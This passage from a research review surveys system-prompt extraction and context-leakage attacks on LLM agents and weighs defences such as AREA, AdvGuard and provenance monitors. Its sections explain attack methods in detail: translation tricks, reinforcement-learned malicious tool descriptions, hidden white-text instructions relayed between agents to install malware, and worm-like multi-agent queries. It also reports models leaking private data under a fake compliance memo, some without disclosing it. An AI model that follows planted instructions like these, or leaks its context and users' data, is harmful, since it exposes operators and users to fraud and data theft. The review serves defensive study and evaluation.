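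These counts do not show that French works better than other approaches. The agent tried a translation technique first and stopped testing each model once it revealed the string, so it used later techniques only on models that had resisted the earlier ones.

The agent could also make repeated attempts, and one success was enough, so the 82% figure is not the chance that a single attempt succeeds. This measure suits settings where attackers can make many attempts, but a bank that locks accounts after a few suspicious messages might see far fewer successes. For the 50 models that resisted extraction, Serpa and colleagues conclude only that the techniques they tried had failed.

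The result may not carry over to real credentials either. The string had no stated meaning, and Serpa and colleagues caution that a model might be less likely to reveal a credit card number. Zheng and colleagues report some support for this in an appendix. In early versions of their defence experiment, they planted API keys and tokens in the prompts but found them impractical to extract. They used four leading models, whereas Nevan covered a whole catalogue, including many cheaper and older ones. The difference may come from the models, the effort put into the attack, or the secrets' resemblance to credentials.

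### Longer and more structured prompts

Nevan's prompt was only a few sentences long. A real agent's prompt can be thousands of tokens long and include tool descriptions, procedures and output formats. Li, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Extracting System Prompt of LLM Services in Complex (Agentic) Settings*, tested whether such prompts are harder to extract. They assembled 150 prompts at five levels of complexity and gave them to GPT-4o.

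| Level | Content | Approximate length in tokens |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | A persona | 100 |
| 2 | A persona with formatting rules or tools | 250 |
| 3 | A persona, formatting rules, tools and multi-step logic | 500 |
| 4 | The same, plus defences against extraction | 600 |
| 5 | Real prompts from commercial services | 4,000 or more |

A simple attack recovered less of the prompt at each successive level, on all five similarity measures. The experiment does not isolate the cause, because length, structure and defences increase together. The real prompts at level 5 also differ from the synthetic ones in ways unrelated to length.

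In a second test, the model wrote out its reasoning, its tool calls and a final answer, and a script passed only the final answer to the attacker. Extraction was again less successful. Many agents already work this way, since users see a completed action or a short reply, not the text that led to it.

Li and colleagues then built ExtraHerO, an attack for complex prompts. It starts from a template of the usual sections of a system prompt and tries to fill them in one at a time. After each answer, one language model lists what is still missing from the draft and another writes the next query to fill the gap. The attack stops when answers no longer add new words. If new material keeps arriving but the list of gaps stays the same, it takes this as a sign that the target is inventing text and starts again from a different direction.

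ExtraHerO, an attack designed for complex prompts, produced reconstructions with an average semantic similarity of 75% to the originals, the highest of the six methods tested. On a stricter measure, structural keyword matching, the average was 31%. This measure is the share of the original's important terms, such as identities, operations and constraints, that the extraction recovers. The results varied widely from prompt to prompt.

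### Why the success rates differ

Li and colleagues show with an example how a similarity score can mislead. The original instruction tells an agent to access the user's calendar, identify upcoming meetings and summarise them. A false reconstruction, which says the agent must refuse to do each of these things, scores 84% on ROUGE-L, a measure of shared word sequences, because nearly all the words match. A reconstruction that correctly describes the task in different words scores 27%.

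Comparing meaning with embeddings reduces this problem but doesn't remove it. PRSA, an earlier method in their tests, achieved an average semantic similarity of 63% while recovering less than 5% of the structural keywords. Li and colleagues used a different embedding method from Zheng and colleagues, so the two sets of scores aren't directly comparable. Still, the result shows that a prompt extracted with middling similarity may match the original's topic but contain few of its actual rules.

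Keyword matching also has a weakness, because it does not penalise additions. ExtraHerO recovered an inventory agent's three tools and its rule for stock below ten units, and scored 100% on that prompt. But the extracted text also included responsibilities for supplier reliability and regulatory compliance that were not in the original, and an attacker would not know which parts to trust.

Suppose the hypothetical bank's agent responds to two extraction attempts by saying that it is a polite assistant, helps with refunds, and cannot share confidential details. The two answers agree closely, so JustAsk's score would count them as an extraction. They would also be somewhat similar to the real prompt, but they would score badly on keywords because they contain neither the $50 limit nor the name `issue_refund`. If the agent instead answers only "$50", it reveals the value that matters most to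 a fraudster, even though the answer is not very similar to the prompt as a whole.

| Study | What counts as success | Known original? | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zheng and colleagues, 41 models | Answers agree with one another | Only for a few | A model may describe itself consistently without a hidden prompt |
| Serpa and colleagues | One answer contains the planted string | Yes | Shows nothing about recovery of a long prompt |
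| Li and colleagues | Text resembles the original and contains its key terms | Yes | Reversed or invented rules can still score well |

Nevan gives the strongest evidence that most models will reveal a short secret to a persistent attacker. The work on longer prompts shows that recovering a complete and accurate set of instructions is considerably harder, though a short secret is enough for some attacks.

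### Telling the model to keep quiet

The easiest defence is to add an instruction not to reveal the prompt. Zheng and colleagues tested two versions on GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5, Gemini 3 Pro and Grok 4.1 Fast. One was a single-sentence request not to share the model's configuration. The other was a long "attack-aware" description of the extraction techniques, with an instruction to refuse whenever the model recognised one.

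Without a defence, the extracted text had an average similarity of 0.719 to the real prompt. The single-sentence defence reduced this by 6.0%, to 0.676, and the attack-aware instruction reduced it by 18.4%, to 0.587. For Claude Opus 4.5, the single-sentence defence slightly increased similarity, from 0.600 to 0.616.

It is hard to tell from these cuts how much information stayed secret. The researchers built the test prompts from their earlier extractions, so the prompts mostly contained the model's identity, general principles and standard refusals. A model that withheld its prompt completely but answered ordinary questions about itself would still produce text similar to the prompt. Nobody measured how similar that text would be, so part of the remaining 0.587 may not be leakage. If so, the percentage cuts understate the real reduction in leakage.

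The test also favoured the longer instruction because it listed the same families of techniques that the attacker then used. It might work less well against a family it did not list. The researchers did not measure whether the longer instruction made the models refuse legitimate questions.

### Protection and usability in LeakBench

Yang and colleagues, who also found leaks in most of the 1,200 deployed applications they surveyed, measured both sides of this trade-off with a benchmark called LeakBench. It contains 50 realistic system prompts, 200 attack queries for each of three small open-weight models, and about 5,000 ordinary queries. A language model scored from 1 to 10 how much of the prompt each attack revealed. It also scored the quality of the answers to ordinary queries and how closely they matched the undefended application's answers.

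The experiments tested seven existing defences. Four change the wording of the system prompt, for example by adding a fake prompt or repeating part of the real one. Another, PromptKeeper, checks the output. It judges whether a response contains leaked text by using statistics on how likely the model was to produce that response, and replaces suspicious responses with ones generated from a dummy prompt.

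The other two, PromptObfuscation and SysVec, replace the readable prompt with numbers. A language model converts each token into a list of numbers before processing it. PromptObfuscation trains lists that steer the model much as the original prompt did but don't correspond to words. SysVec encodes the instructions as vectors and adds them inside the model. In both cases, the original text is no longer in the context for the model to copy.

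These are the scores for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. The last row is a new defence that Yang and colleagues developed after these tests.

| Defence | Leakage (lower is better) | Answer quality | Match with undefended application |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four changes of wording | 5.63 to 7.09 | 7.13 to 7.59 | 6.59 to 7.03 |
| PromptKeeper | 5.85 | 5.57 | 5.82 |
| PromptObfuscation | 1.12 | 5.34 | 5.16 |
| SysVec | 1.11 | 4.36 | 5.58 |
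| AREA | 1.40 | 7.13 | 6.87 |

Rewording the prompt kept the application useful but let a lot of the prompt leak. Replacing the prompt with numbers nearly stopped the leaks but made the application noticeably worse at its job. Yang and colleagues attribute this decline to the training, which uses a limited set of example answers. A prompt with many rules covers situations that the examples never include, so the replacement can lose those rules. The bank's agent, for example, could keep its refund policy well hidden but no longer follow it correctly.

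PromptKeeper did much better on the other two models, with leakage scores of about 2.5, but it reduced usability on all three. It assumes that ordinary responses have fairly similar likelihoods, so it misclassifies some of the more varied responses in open-ended applications as leaks.

### Attention drift

To find out why instructions fail, Yang and colleagues looked at attention, the mechanism by which a model decides how much each earlier token influences the next one. For the token it is about to write, the model computes a query vector $q$, and for each earlier token $i$ a key vector $k_i$. It compares them to get a score $\ell_i$, then converts the scores into weights $a_i$ that add up to 1:

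$$\ell_i = \frac{q \cdot k_i}{\sqrt{d_k}}, \qquad a_i = \frac{e^{\ell_i}}{\sum_j e^{\ell_j}}$$

$d_k$ is the length of the key vectors. The second formula, known as softmax, uses an exponential that magnifies differences between scores, so a token with a score of 3 gets about 7.4 times the weight of one with a score of 1.

The researchers compared the average attention on the tokens of the defensive instruction, $A_{\text{def}}$, with the average on the tokens of the attacker's query, $A_{\text{adv}}$:

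$$\text{DAR} = \frac{A_{\text{def}}}{A_{\text{def}} + A_{\text{adv}}}$$

A value near 0 means the attack gets almost all the attention, and a value near 1 means the defence does. Yang and colleagues ran 200,000 tests on each model, combining 10 system prompts, 200 attacks and 100 defensive instructions. Successful attacks tended to have lower values than failed ones, and the difference was already present at the first token of the model's answer. They call this shift towards the attack "attention drift".

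The imbalance between attack and defence tokens was almost absent from the model's internal representations but clear in the scores $\ell_i$, because a model about to answer a query has a query vector that matches the query's words. Softmax then widened the gap. In Mistral-7B, for instance, 8.7% of the attack tokens had scores of zero or above, compared with 5.8% of the defence tokens.

This explains why a more strongly worded instruction may help so little, since it still competes with the text the model is answering. But the measurements are correlations. A model may attend more to a request because it is going to comply with it, in which case the attention pattern would not be causing the failure.

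### How AREA works

AREA, short for Attention Re-Anchoring, tries to correct the drift without replacing the system prompt. It keeps the original prompt $p_{\text{sys}}$, adds a defensive instruction $p_{\text{def}}$, and puts a short trained sequence $s$ between the instruction and the user's message:

$$p = [\,p_{\text{sys}} \,\|\, p_{\text{def}} \,\|\, s \,\|\, p_{\text{usr}}\,]$$

The sequence $s$ is a soft prompt, which means that it consists of lists of numbers and not of words. Yang and colleagues train only these numbers and leave the model's weights unchanged. The training minimises a weighted sum of three losses, which are penalties for unwanted behaviour:

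$$s^* = \arg\min_s \left(\lambda_t \mathcal{L}_t + \lambda_b \mathcal{L}_b + \lambda_u \mathcal{L}_u\right)$$

The attention loss $\mathcal{L}_t$ is high when the first token of the answer attends more to the user's message than to the defensive instruction. With a tiny constant $\varepsilon$ to prevent division by zero, it averages the following over ordinary queries:

$$-\log \frac{A_{\text{def}}}{A_{\text{usr}} + \varepsilon}$$

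The behaviour loss $\mathcal{L}_b$ uses attack queries. The defensive instruction specifies a fixed refusal sentence, and the loss is high when the model gives that sentence a low probability. The usability loss $\mathcal{L}_u$ uses ordinary queries again. It compares the model's next-token probabilities with and without the defence and penalises any difference. The weights $\lambda$ let the developer decide how much usability to give up for protection.

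For the bank, the behaviour loss would train the agent to answer an extraction attempt with its fixed refusal, and the usability loss would train it to handle a disputed card payment as it did before.

Training used 200 ordinary questions and only 20 attacks, and took about nine minutes per prompt on one high-end processor. On Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, leakage fell to 1.40, compared with 6.14 for a defensive instruction alone, while answer quality dropped only from 7.64 to 7.13. On the other two models, AREA again leaked slightly more than SysVec but kept the application much more useful.

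AREA's success fits the attention-drift explanation but does not prove it. The behaviour loss trains the model directly to refuse, which might reduce leakage even if attention played no part in the original failure.

Yang and colleagues also tested attacks adapted to the defence. Queries written to exploit AREA's design had little effect. Leakage rose when they let an automated attacker keep the queries whose answers were closest to the real prompt. After 90 rounds, the semantic similarity reached about 0.67, mostly through paraphrases. This is an estimate of the worst case, because a real attacker would not have the prompt to compare answers against.

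The main practical limit is that inserting a soft prompt requires control over how the model processes its input. The company that hosts a model has that control, but a bank that calls a commercial model through a text API does not. In one case study, the agent software accepted only text, so the researchers had to convert the soft prompt into ordinary text, and AREA still kept leakage low.

### Filtering outputs and detecting attacks

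A developer without such access can still add an output filter, which compares each response with the system prompt and removes text that matches. *Detecting and Mitigating Query-Based System Prompt Leakage Attacks* (Nayan, Ji and colleagues, 2026) tested such a filter against two automated attacks on four open models. The attacks reproduced the exact prompt in 73% to 95% of cases with no defence, and in 0% to 19% with the filter.

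However, semantic similarity stayed between 0.33 and 0.63, so the meaning may still have largely leaked in different wording. A filter that looks for matching text will miss a French translation, and a filter on the chat will miss text sent in a tool call's arguments.

Nayan and colleagues propose AdvGuard, which examines only the user's queries, not the system prompt or the responses. A small classifier first scores each query on its own and blocks obvious attempts. AdvGuard then looks for attacks spread over many queries that each seem harmless.

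AdvGuard builds a graph for each session. Each query is a point, linked to the most similar earlier query if their similarity exceeds a threshold. An attacker who keeps rephrasing the same request creates a large group of strongly linked points. When a group reaches 30 queries, a statistical test checks whether its total similarity is unusually high. If it is, a neural network uses the pattern of links to classify the group as an attack or as harmless activity, such as a user repeatedly editing the same essay. If the network classifies the group as an attack, AdvGuard blocks the rest of the session.

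In tests that mixed attacks with ordinary queries, AdvGuard caught 91% to 100% of the attack queries and wrongly flagged at most 3.4% of the ordinary ones. Two existing filters that check each query separately caught about 35% and 71% of the queries from LeakAgent, an attack trained by reinforcement learning. When AdvGuard screened the two automated attacks as they ran, exact reproduction of the prompt fell to 1% or less.

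Nayan and colleagues measured similarly low leakage with AdvGuard, PromptKeeper and prompt obfuscation, so AdvGuard's main advantage is that it needs less access. PromptKeeper did well in this study but protected Llama-3.1 only weakly in LeakBench, which used different attacks and scores. The four models Nayan and colleagues tested were small or old, including GPT-2 from 2019. None of the figures shows how well these defences would protect a leading commercial model.

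False alarms could be a bigger problem in practice than in the tests, where one query in ten was an attack. Suppose 100 of every 100,000 messages to the bank's agent are extraction attempts, and a detector catches 95% of them and wrongly flags 1% of the rest. It would catch 95 attacks and flag 999 ordinary messages, so about 91% of its alarms would be false. If each alarm ended the session, the bank would cut off many more ordinary customers than attackers.

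AdvGuard's graph also cannot help against attacks that succeed quickly. Most of the models in the JustAsk experiment answered after one request, long before a group could reach 30 queries. Only the initial classifier could stop such an attack. On its own, it caught at least 95% of attack queries in one set of tests but only 69% in another. All the test queries were in English, so the tests don't show how it would handle the multilingual requests that worked in Nevan. An attacker can also avoid the graph by spreading queries over several accounts, because AdvGuard links queries only within a single session.

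## Experiments on disclosure through tools and between agents

Most of the defences described so far guard the conversation between a user and a model. An agent also writes arguments for its tools, and these may include text that it would refuse to put in a chat reply.

ToolLeak, an attack on coding agents, obtains system prompts through tool parameters. Developers train models to refuse requests for their instructions, but a tool description doesn't look like such a request. It lists the information a tool needs, which the model is supposed to supply from its context. Suppose the bank installs a translation tool with a parameter called `guidelines`, and the tool's description says that accurate translation depends on the assistant's full guidelines. The agent might fill in its system prompt there, even though it would refuse a customer who asked for the same text. A chat filter checks only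 the chat reply, which would contain just the translation.

### Tools designed to collect context

Jia, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *ContextLeak*, trained a language model to write tool descriptions that cause an agent to leak its context through a tool's arguments. The attack works only if the agent chooses the attacker's tool, the model copies its context into the arguments, and the tool sends those arguments to the attacker. Earlier attacks neglected the copying. Sending the arguments is trivial if the tool runs on the attacker's own server, because the harness delivers them there as part of a normal call.

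ContextLeak targets the user's latest message, the conversation history and the list of installed tools, but not system prompts. Of these targets, only the tool list is information about the agent itself.

They trained the attack model by reinforcement learning, which rewards outputs that work. Qwen-3-8B, a small open-weight model, wrote many candidate names and descriptions for a tool. For each candidate, the researchers added the tool to a simulated user's agent, recorded what the agent did, and calculated a reward:

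$$R = \begin{cases} 1 + R_{\text{arg}} & \text{if the agent chose the tool} \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

For the tool list, $R_{\text{arg}}$ is the share of the user's tools that the agent named in the arguments. If the user had four tools and the agent passed on three of their names, the reward was 1.75. For messages and histories, the researchers compared the true context $C$ with the argument $A$ word by word:

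$$R_{\text{arg}} = \frac{1}{2}\left(1 - \frac{\text{Lev}(C, A)}{\max(|C|, |A|)}\right) + \frac{1}{2}\, r_{\text{len}}$$

$\text{Lev}(C, A)$ is the number of words one would have to insert, delete or replace to turn one text into the other. The term $r_{\text{len}}$ falls as the texts' lengths diverge, which discourages both omissions and padding.

The trained model wrote descriptions that presented the tool as the standard first step for a kind of task and the extra information as a technical requirement. The descriptions contained no explicit instruction to leak anything.

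Training used 800 simulated users with three to five legitimate tools each, and their agents all ran on Qwen-3-8B. The researchers then tried the malicious tools on new users and on agents running other models. These are the results for the tool list:

| Model running the agent | Agent chose the malicious tool | Share of tool names passed on when it did |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen-3-8B | 86% | 65% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 60% | 73% |
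| Gemma-4-E4B | 60% | 78% |
| Qwen-3.5-9B | 70% | 83% |
| GPT-4.1 | 56% | 87% |
| GPT-5-mini | 66% | 92% |
| GPT-5.1 | 85% | 84% |

Multiplying the two columns gives the average share of tool names leaked across all users, about 71% for GPT-5.1 and 49% for GPT-4.1. An agent that chooses a tool doesn't always pass on its own context. ToolHijacker, an earlier attack that the researchers adapted for comparison, got Qwen-3-8B to choose the tool 69% of the time but obtained only 29% of the tool names in those cases.

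The attack was much less successful against Claude Code running on Claude Sonnet 4.6 than in the main experiment. The researchers gave it 100 tasks, each with 20 tools, one of which was malicious and meant to collect the conversation history. Claude Code chose the malicious tool 22 times, and when it did, it passed on most of the history. The model, the harness and the number of competing tools all differed from the main experiment, so the result doesn't show which of them reduced the rate.

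ContextLeak works only after someone has installed the malicious tool. This is a serious obstacle to attacking the bank's agent, because the bank chooses the agent's tools and customers can't add any. It is a smaller obstacle to attacking coding agents and personal assistants, whose users often install tools from public directories.

An attacker with an installed tool may also have easier ways to learn about the agent. Jia and colleagues note that agents usually keep their tool lists in files or databases, which a malicious tool could read directly if it had the agent's file permissions. ContextLeak is therefore most useful to an attacker when the tool runs elsewhere or has no file access. It is also more useful for obtaining conversations than tool lists, since a tool normally receives only the part of a conversation that the model passes to it.

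### Defences against malicious descriptions

Jia and colleagues first tested defences that retrain a model to ignore instructions in untrusted text. With no defence, an agent running Llama-3-8B-Instruct chose the tool for collecting user messages 43% of the time. StruQ and SecAlign reduced this to 8% and 10% respectively, but the rate was 42% with Meta-SecAlign, a newer version.

The researchers attribute the two successes mainly to damage from retraining, which made the models worse at using any tool. Their figures only partly support this. The quality of the arguments for legitimate tools fell from 3.55 out of ten to 2.83 and 2.57, but the rate of choosing the correct legitimate tool fell only slightly, from 18% to 15% and 17%. A model that picks the right tool less than one time in five is also a poor substitute for a deployed agent, so the test is weak evidence of how these defences would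 work on a stronger model.

Detectors that scan tool descriptions before installation did worse. The researchers tested four of them on 200 malicious and 200 legitimate descriptions. Each missed at least 97% of the malicious ones, because it looked for suspicious instructions and the malicious descriptions read like ordinary documentation. One detector, MCPScan, can also analyse a tool's code, but the researchers tested only its check on descriptions because their tools contained harmless dummy code. Its code analysis might catch a real malicious tool whose code sends data to a stranger, though it could not inspect code that runs on the attacker's server.

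The agent's software could instead check the arguments before each tool call, but a filter that blocked all private information would stop the agent from working, because legitimate tools need some of it. For example, a tool that emails a customer about her refund has to receive her address and the amount.

### Ordinary tools and misleading documents

An attacker can also exploit a legitimate tool. *The Claws in Plain Sight* (Dong, Lu and colleagues, 2026) tested an attack in which the attacker controls only a document, such as a compliance memo, that the agent reads during a normal task. In the document, the attacker claims that the tool's arguments must include certain private details.

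The researchers ran 120 sessions. In each, they gave a model a fictional person's age, gender, income bracket and occupation and asked it to draft a neutral product offer. The required output had fields that could hold all four details. They tested each of five models once on every combination of six pressure levels and four privacy policies. The lowest pressure level had no memo, and the highest had a memo claiming that a compliance lead had overridden the rules. The strictest policy banned the four details and gave the ban priority over any memo.

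The table shows how many of the six sessions under each policy leaked at least one detail.

| Model | No stated rule | "Use minimal data" | Explicit ban | Ban that outranks memos | Total of 24 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 6 | 5 | 4 | 0 | 15 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 6 | 4 | 1 | 0 | 11 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 4 | 5 | 5 | 4 | 18 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 4 | 2 | 2 | 3 | 11 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0 | 2 | 2 | 1 | 5 |

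The first column is a baseline, because in those sessions nobody had told the model not to fill in the form. In the other 90 sessions the model had a stated rule, and it leaked in 40 of them. The strictest policy stopped leaks from both DeepSeek models but not from the Claude models. Each cell has only six sessions, so the differences between models are only rough estimates. Haiku's low total also partly reflects a technical problem, because the researchers could recover arguments from only 14 of its 24 responses, and all five of its leaks came from those 14.

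Monitoring the models' prose alone would have missed many of these leaks. The researchers searched the responses for wording that admitted an exception to the privacy rule. The DeepSeek models leaked in 26 sessions and never used such wording. Claude Sonnet 4.6 often discussed the conflict openly but still leaked.

An argument can also reveal a private fact without stating it, for instance if the agent offers a luxury product only to people with high incomes. Dong and colleagues tested this by changing only the person's income. The two DeepSeek models recommended the same product tier in all 60 calls, so the researchers found no hidden influence. The texts varied between calls, but they varied just as much when the income stayed the same. Without that comparison, a researcher could have mistaken the ordinary variation for a leak.

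The experiment is narrower than an attack on a deployed agent. Each model received a single block of text and wrote text formatted as a tool call, which the researchers saved but did not send. The private details also described a user rather than the model's own instructions, and a model might disclose its instructions more or less readily than profile fields that a form appears to require.

Dong and colleagues propose a monitor that sits between the model and the tools. It records each protected value's source and the purposes, destinations and fields for which the value is allowed, and it blocks any call that breaks those rules. In a small test on prepared calls, the monitor blocked all 21 forbidden calls and allowed all three permitted ones. The bank could use such a monitor to stop `send_email` from sending the exact text of the system prompt to a customer. The monitor recognises only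 exact values and conversions that the developer has registered, so, like the output filter, it can miss reworded text.

### Comparing models with and without tools

In *Whispers in the Machine*, Evertz, Chlosta and colleagues (2024) tested whether giving a model tools makes it worse at keeping secrets. Like the Nevan audit, their study used a planted string. The attacker only needed a way to put text into one of the user's existing, legitimate tools, for example by sending an email.

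In a first demonstration, an agent had access to Google's email and file storage. A user asked it to summarise an email that contained hidden instructions to find a file and send its contents to the attacker. The researchers ran this test 100 times on each of two Llama 3.1 models, and the agent sent the password in the file in 198 of the 200 runs.

The main experiment covered ten agents built on six models. Each agent had email, notes, a calendar and cloud storage, and the researchers created 20 scenarios by varying which of these held the secret and which held the attack. They used 14 types of attack, and every agent leaked. Simply asking for the secret worked in 1% to 7% of attempts on most agents and in 39% on one built on Llama 3.1 70B. The attacks raised these rates by a factor of 1.3 to 8. Five defences, including input classifiers and markers around untrusted text, reduced leakage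 by a factor of 1.5 to 2.7, but no agent became fully safe.

To find the cause, the researchers tested two simpler arrangements. In one, the model had no tools and the secret was in its system prompt. In the other, the model had a single tool, the secret was in the tool's data, and the attacker told the model to fetch it.

| Model | No tools, secret in the system prompt | One tool, secret in its data |
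|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 14.6% | 20.3% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 22.4% | 63.0% |

Evertz and colleagues conclude that tools increase leakage. They suggest this happens because developers train models for safety and for tool use separately, which leaves gaps between the two. However, adding the tool also moved the secret from the system prompt to a tool result, so the comparison doesn't isolate the tool's effect. The secret in the system prompt is next to the instruction to protect it, while the secret in a tool result arrives later, as the answer to a request the agent is already carrying out. Testing an agent with a tool installed but the secret still in the system prompt would show whether the tool alone makes a difference. Of the three setups, this would also most closely match an agent whose hidden instructions an attacker wants.

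The larger model leaked more in both arrangements, and the researchers think its stronger abilities may make it easier to attack. Very small models can look safer than they are because they often fail to operate the tools. All the models date from 2024 or earlier, so the percentages are a poor guide to current agents.

### Requests from other agents

One agent can also learn about another and act on what it knows. In the Claude Code experiment, the main agent persuaded its subagents to reveal their prompts. *The Dark Side of LLMs* (Lupinacci, Pironti and colleagues, 2025) studied a system in which one agent knew that another could run commands on a computer.

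The first agent answered users' questions from a collection of documents. It could not run commands itself, but it had information that the second agent had a terminal. The researchers hid an instruction in one document, in tiny white text on a white background. When a user asked an ordinary question, the first agent retrieved the document and passed the hidden command to the second agent, which installed malware, while the user still got a normal answer.

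For comparison, the researchers gave a terminal to a single agent and delivered the instruction either in the chat or in a document. They tested 18 models with six versions of the malicious prompt and ran each version up to three times. They counted a model as vulnerable if the attack succeeded in any run. Seventeen models were vulnerable to the chat attack, 15 to the document attack and all 18 to the attack through another agent.

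A single success in up to 18 runs is a lenient criterion, so the detailed results are more informative. The table shows how many of the six versions worked on each model.

| Model | Chat | Document | Through another agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| GPT-4o | 4 | 3 | 4 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 6 | 2 | 5 |
| GPT-4.1 | 4 | 3 | 5 |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 1 | 1 | 4 |
| Claude 4 Opus | 2 | 1 | 5 |
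| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 5 | 6 | 5 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 3 | 0 | 5 |
| Magistral Medium | 4 | 6 | 4 |
| Mistral Large | 5 | 6 | 5 |
| Mistral Small | 5 | 6 | 5 |
| Devstral 24B | 6 | 1 | 5 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 6 | 0 | 5 |
| Llama 4 16x17B | 0 | 0 | 4 |
| Qwen3 14B | 6 | 6 | 5 |
| Qwen3 30B | 5 | 6 | 6 |
| DeepSeek-R1 70B (tool-calling version) | 6 | 4 | 4 |

Across all models, the chat attack worked with 74% of the combinations of model and prompt, the document attack with 58%, and the attack through another agent with 81%. Going through another agent increased success most for models that resisted the other attacks, such as Llama 4 and the two Claude models. For several others, it made little difference or slightly reduced the number of versions that worked.

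Lupinacci and colleagues conclude that models trust requests from other agents more than requests from people. Their experiment changed the message as well as the sender, so it doesn't isolate the effect of trust. The chat and document versions of the attack surrounded the command with pushy, suspicious wording. The first agent removed that wording and forwarded only the command, so the second agent had less reason to suspect an attack. The second agent's system prompt also said that other agents would call on it to complete operations. Sending the same bare command from a human user would have shown how much the sender mattered.

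The attacker needed to know very little about the system, because the first agent already had the information it needed to send a command to the right place. Hiding the architecture from outsiders would therefore not have prevented the attack. The attack might have failed if the architecture had been hidden from the first agent, but an agent can't delegate work without information about what the others can do.

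Limiting the second agent's tool helped in one case. The researchers repeated the attacks on three models with a tool meant to run only `ping`, a program that checks whether another computer responds. In the chat and document attacks, the agents added the malicious command after the network address, and the tool executed both. In the attack through another agent, the second agent passed on only the address, so the attack failed. That attack succeeded again on all three models when the tool ran `find`, a file-search program that can also execute commands. A tool that rejected anything other than a valid address would have stopped all the `ping` attacks.

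### Reconstructing a whole system from outside

Developers may connect agents so that each passes its output to the next. An outsider can send text to the first agent and read the last agent's reply, but cannot see the messages in between. Ordinary extraction attacks often extract only the first agent's prompt, and even that may not appear in the final reply.

*IP Leakage Attacks Targeting LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes an attack called MASLEAK. The attacker needs no malicious tool, only access to the public interface and a rough idea of what the system is for. The attacker's query spreads like a computer worm, instructing each agent to reveal its instructions and tools and to pass both the query and the collected answers to the next agent.

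For the attacker to learn about a particular agent, the query must reach it, the agent must leak, and the leaked text must survive until the final reply:

$$P(\text{extraction}) = P(\text{reach}) \times P(\text{leak}) \times P(\text{survive})$$

Suppose the bank's support agent sends disputed charges to a fraud agent, which passes its findings to a third agent that writes to the customer. If the query reaches the fraud agent 90% of the time, the fraud agent then leaks 80% of the time, and the leaked text reaches the customer 90% of the time, the attack succeeds in about 65% of attempts. If the bank allows the fraud agent to return only "approve", "reject" or "refer", leaked text almost never reaches the customer, so the attack almost always fails no matter how easily the fraud agent leaks.

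Wang and colleagues built 810 multi-agent applications covering 30 kinds of task, so they could check what they extracted against the original prompts and connections. They report an average success rate of 87% for extracting system prompts and task instructions. The success rate for the architecture (the number of agents and the links between them) was 92% in most cases. They also extracted information from applications on two real platforms, Coze and CrewAI. The main figures come from synthetic applications whose agents passed free text to one another, and a system with stricter message formats should be harder to reconstruct.

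Earlier attempts to map these links asked agents for their identifiers, and a simple keyword filter can block such questions. *WebWeaver* (2026) instead infers the links from what the agents say to one another while working. Its attacker has to control one agent inside the system, a demanding requirement comparable to ContextLeak's installed tool. A customer of the bank would not have that access, but a company that supplied one of the agents might.

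Other researchers have begun to design defences that hide the links between agents. *Concealing LLM-Based Multi-Agent Topology via Phantom Structure Injection* (2026) proposes adding false structure to mislead an attacker who has only the public interface. *Illusion* (2026) assumes that an attacker can obtain the agents' intermediate messages in order, and proposes disguising the real links without changing how the system behaves. It argues that an attacker with a map of the links can single out the most critical agents. In the bank's system, that would probably be the fraud agent, since its verdict decides whether a disputed charge is refunded.

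## Experiments on how much the information helps an attacker

An attacker who learns which of a bank's AI agents matters most still has to get something from that agent, such as an undeserved refund or another customer's data. To measure how much the information helps, researchers have to compare attackers who have it with attackers who don't.

### What a fair test would look like

Suppose researchers recruit attackers to win undeserved refunds from a copy of the bank's agent. They give one group the system prompt and tool descriptions, and the other only what an ordinary customer can see. Both groups use the same model to write their attacks and get the same number of attempts. The uplift is the difference between the two groups' success rates.

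Experiments should compare informed attacks with the best attacks that uninformed people could write, because weaker ones would exaggerate the value of the information. For example, an uninformed attacker who guesses a tool name wrong may do worse than one who asks the agent for a refund in plain words.

It would also help to give a third group a realistic but false prompt. Attackers with a detailed prompt will probably write longer and more specific attacks, which may work better even if the details are false. If the third group did as well as the first, the bank would gain little by keeping the real prompt secret.

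The researchers also have to decide how to count the effort of getting the information. If the attackers must extract the prompt by querying the bank's live agent, those queries should count toward the number they are allowed. If they can read it on their own computer, as with many coding agents, getting it takes almost no effort.

Small effects need large experiments. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between success rates $p_1$ and $p_2$ at the usual 5% significance level, each group needs about this many independent attempts:

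$$n \approx \frac{(1.96 + 0.84)^2\,[\,p_1(1-p_1) + p_2(1-p_2)\,]}{(p_1 - p_2)^2}$$

Detecting a rise in attack success rate from 25% to 30% takes about 1,250 attempts per group, assuming 80% power and a 5% significance level, while detecting a rise from 25% to 60% takes fewer than 30. An experiment with ten attempts per target can therefore miss all but very large effects.

### Knowing the user's and the model's names

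*AgentDojo* (Debenedetti, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) includes an early test of attacker knowledge. The benchmark gives an agent ordinary tasks, such as paying a bill, and plants malicious instructions in the data that the agent's tools return. Each of its 629 test cases pairs a user's task with an attacker's goal. Ordinary code then checks the simulated accounts and inboxes to see whether the attacker succeeded.

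The main attack is a planted message that claims to come from the user and tells the model to do something else first. The neutral version refers only to "the model" and "the user", and other versions use names. These are the results for an agent running GPT-4o:

| Names in the planted message | Attack success rate | Change in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| None | 45.8% | |
| Correct user | 46.1% | +0.3 |
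| Correct model | 44.8% | −1.0 |
| Correct user and model | 47.7% | +1.9 |
| Wrong user | 23.2% | −22.6 |
| Wrong model | 23.7% | −22.1 |

The success rate was 1.9 percentage points higher when the attacker knew both names. That is about 12 more successes in 629 cases, which could easily be chance. If the two sets of runs were independent, the margin of error on the difference would be about ±5.5 points. Both versions used the same cases, so a paired analysis might narrow the margin, but it would need each case's result under both versions.

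Wrong names had a much larger effect and cut the success rate roughly in half. Compared with an attacker who guesses wrongly, one who knows both names therefore seems to have an advantage of 24 points or more. But nobody has to guess, because the neutral message works nearly as well as the one with the correct names. On these figures, an attacker would need to be about 99% sure of the user's name before using it was worth the risk:

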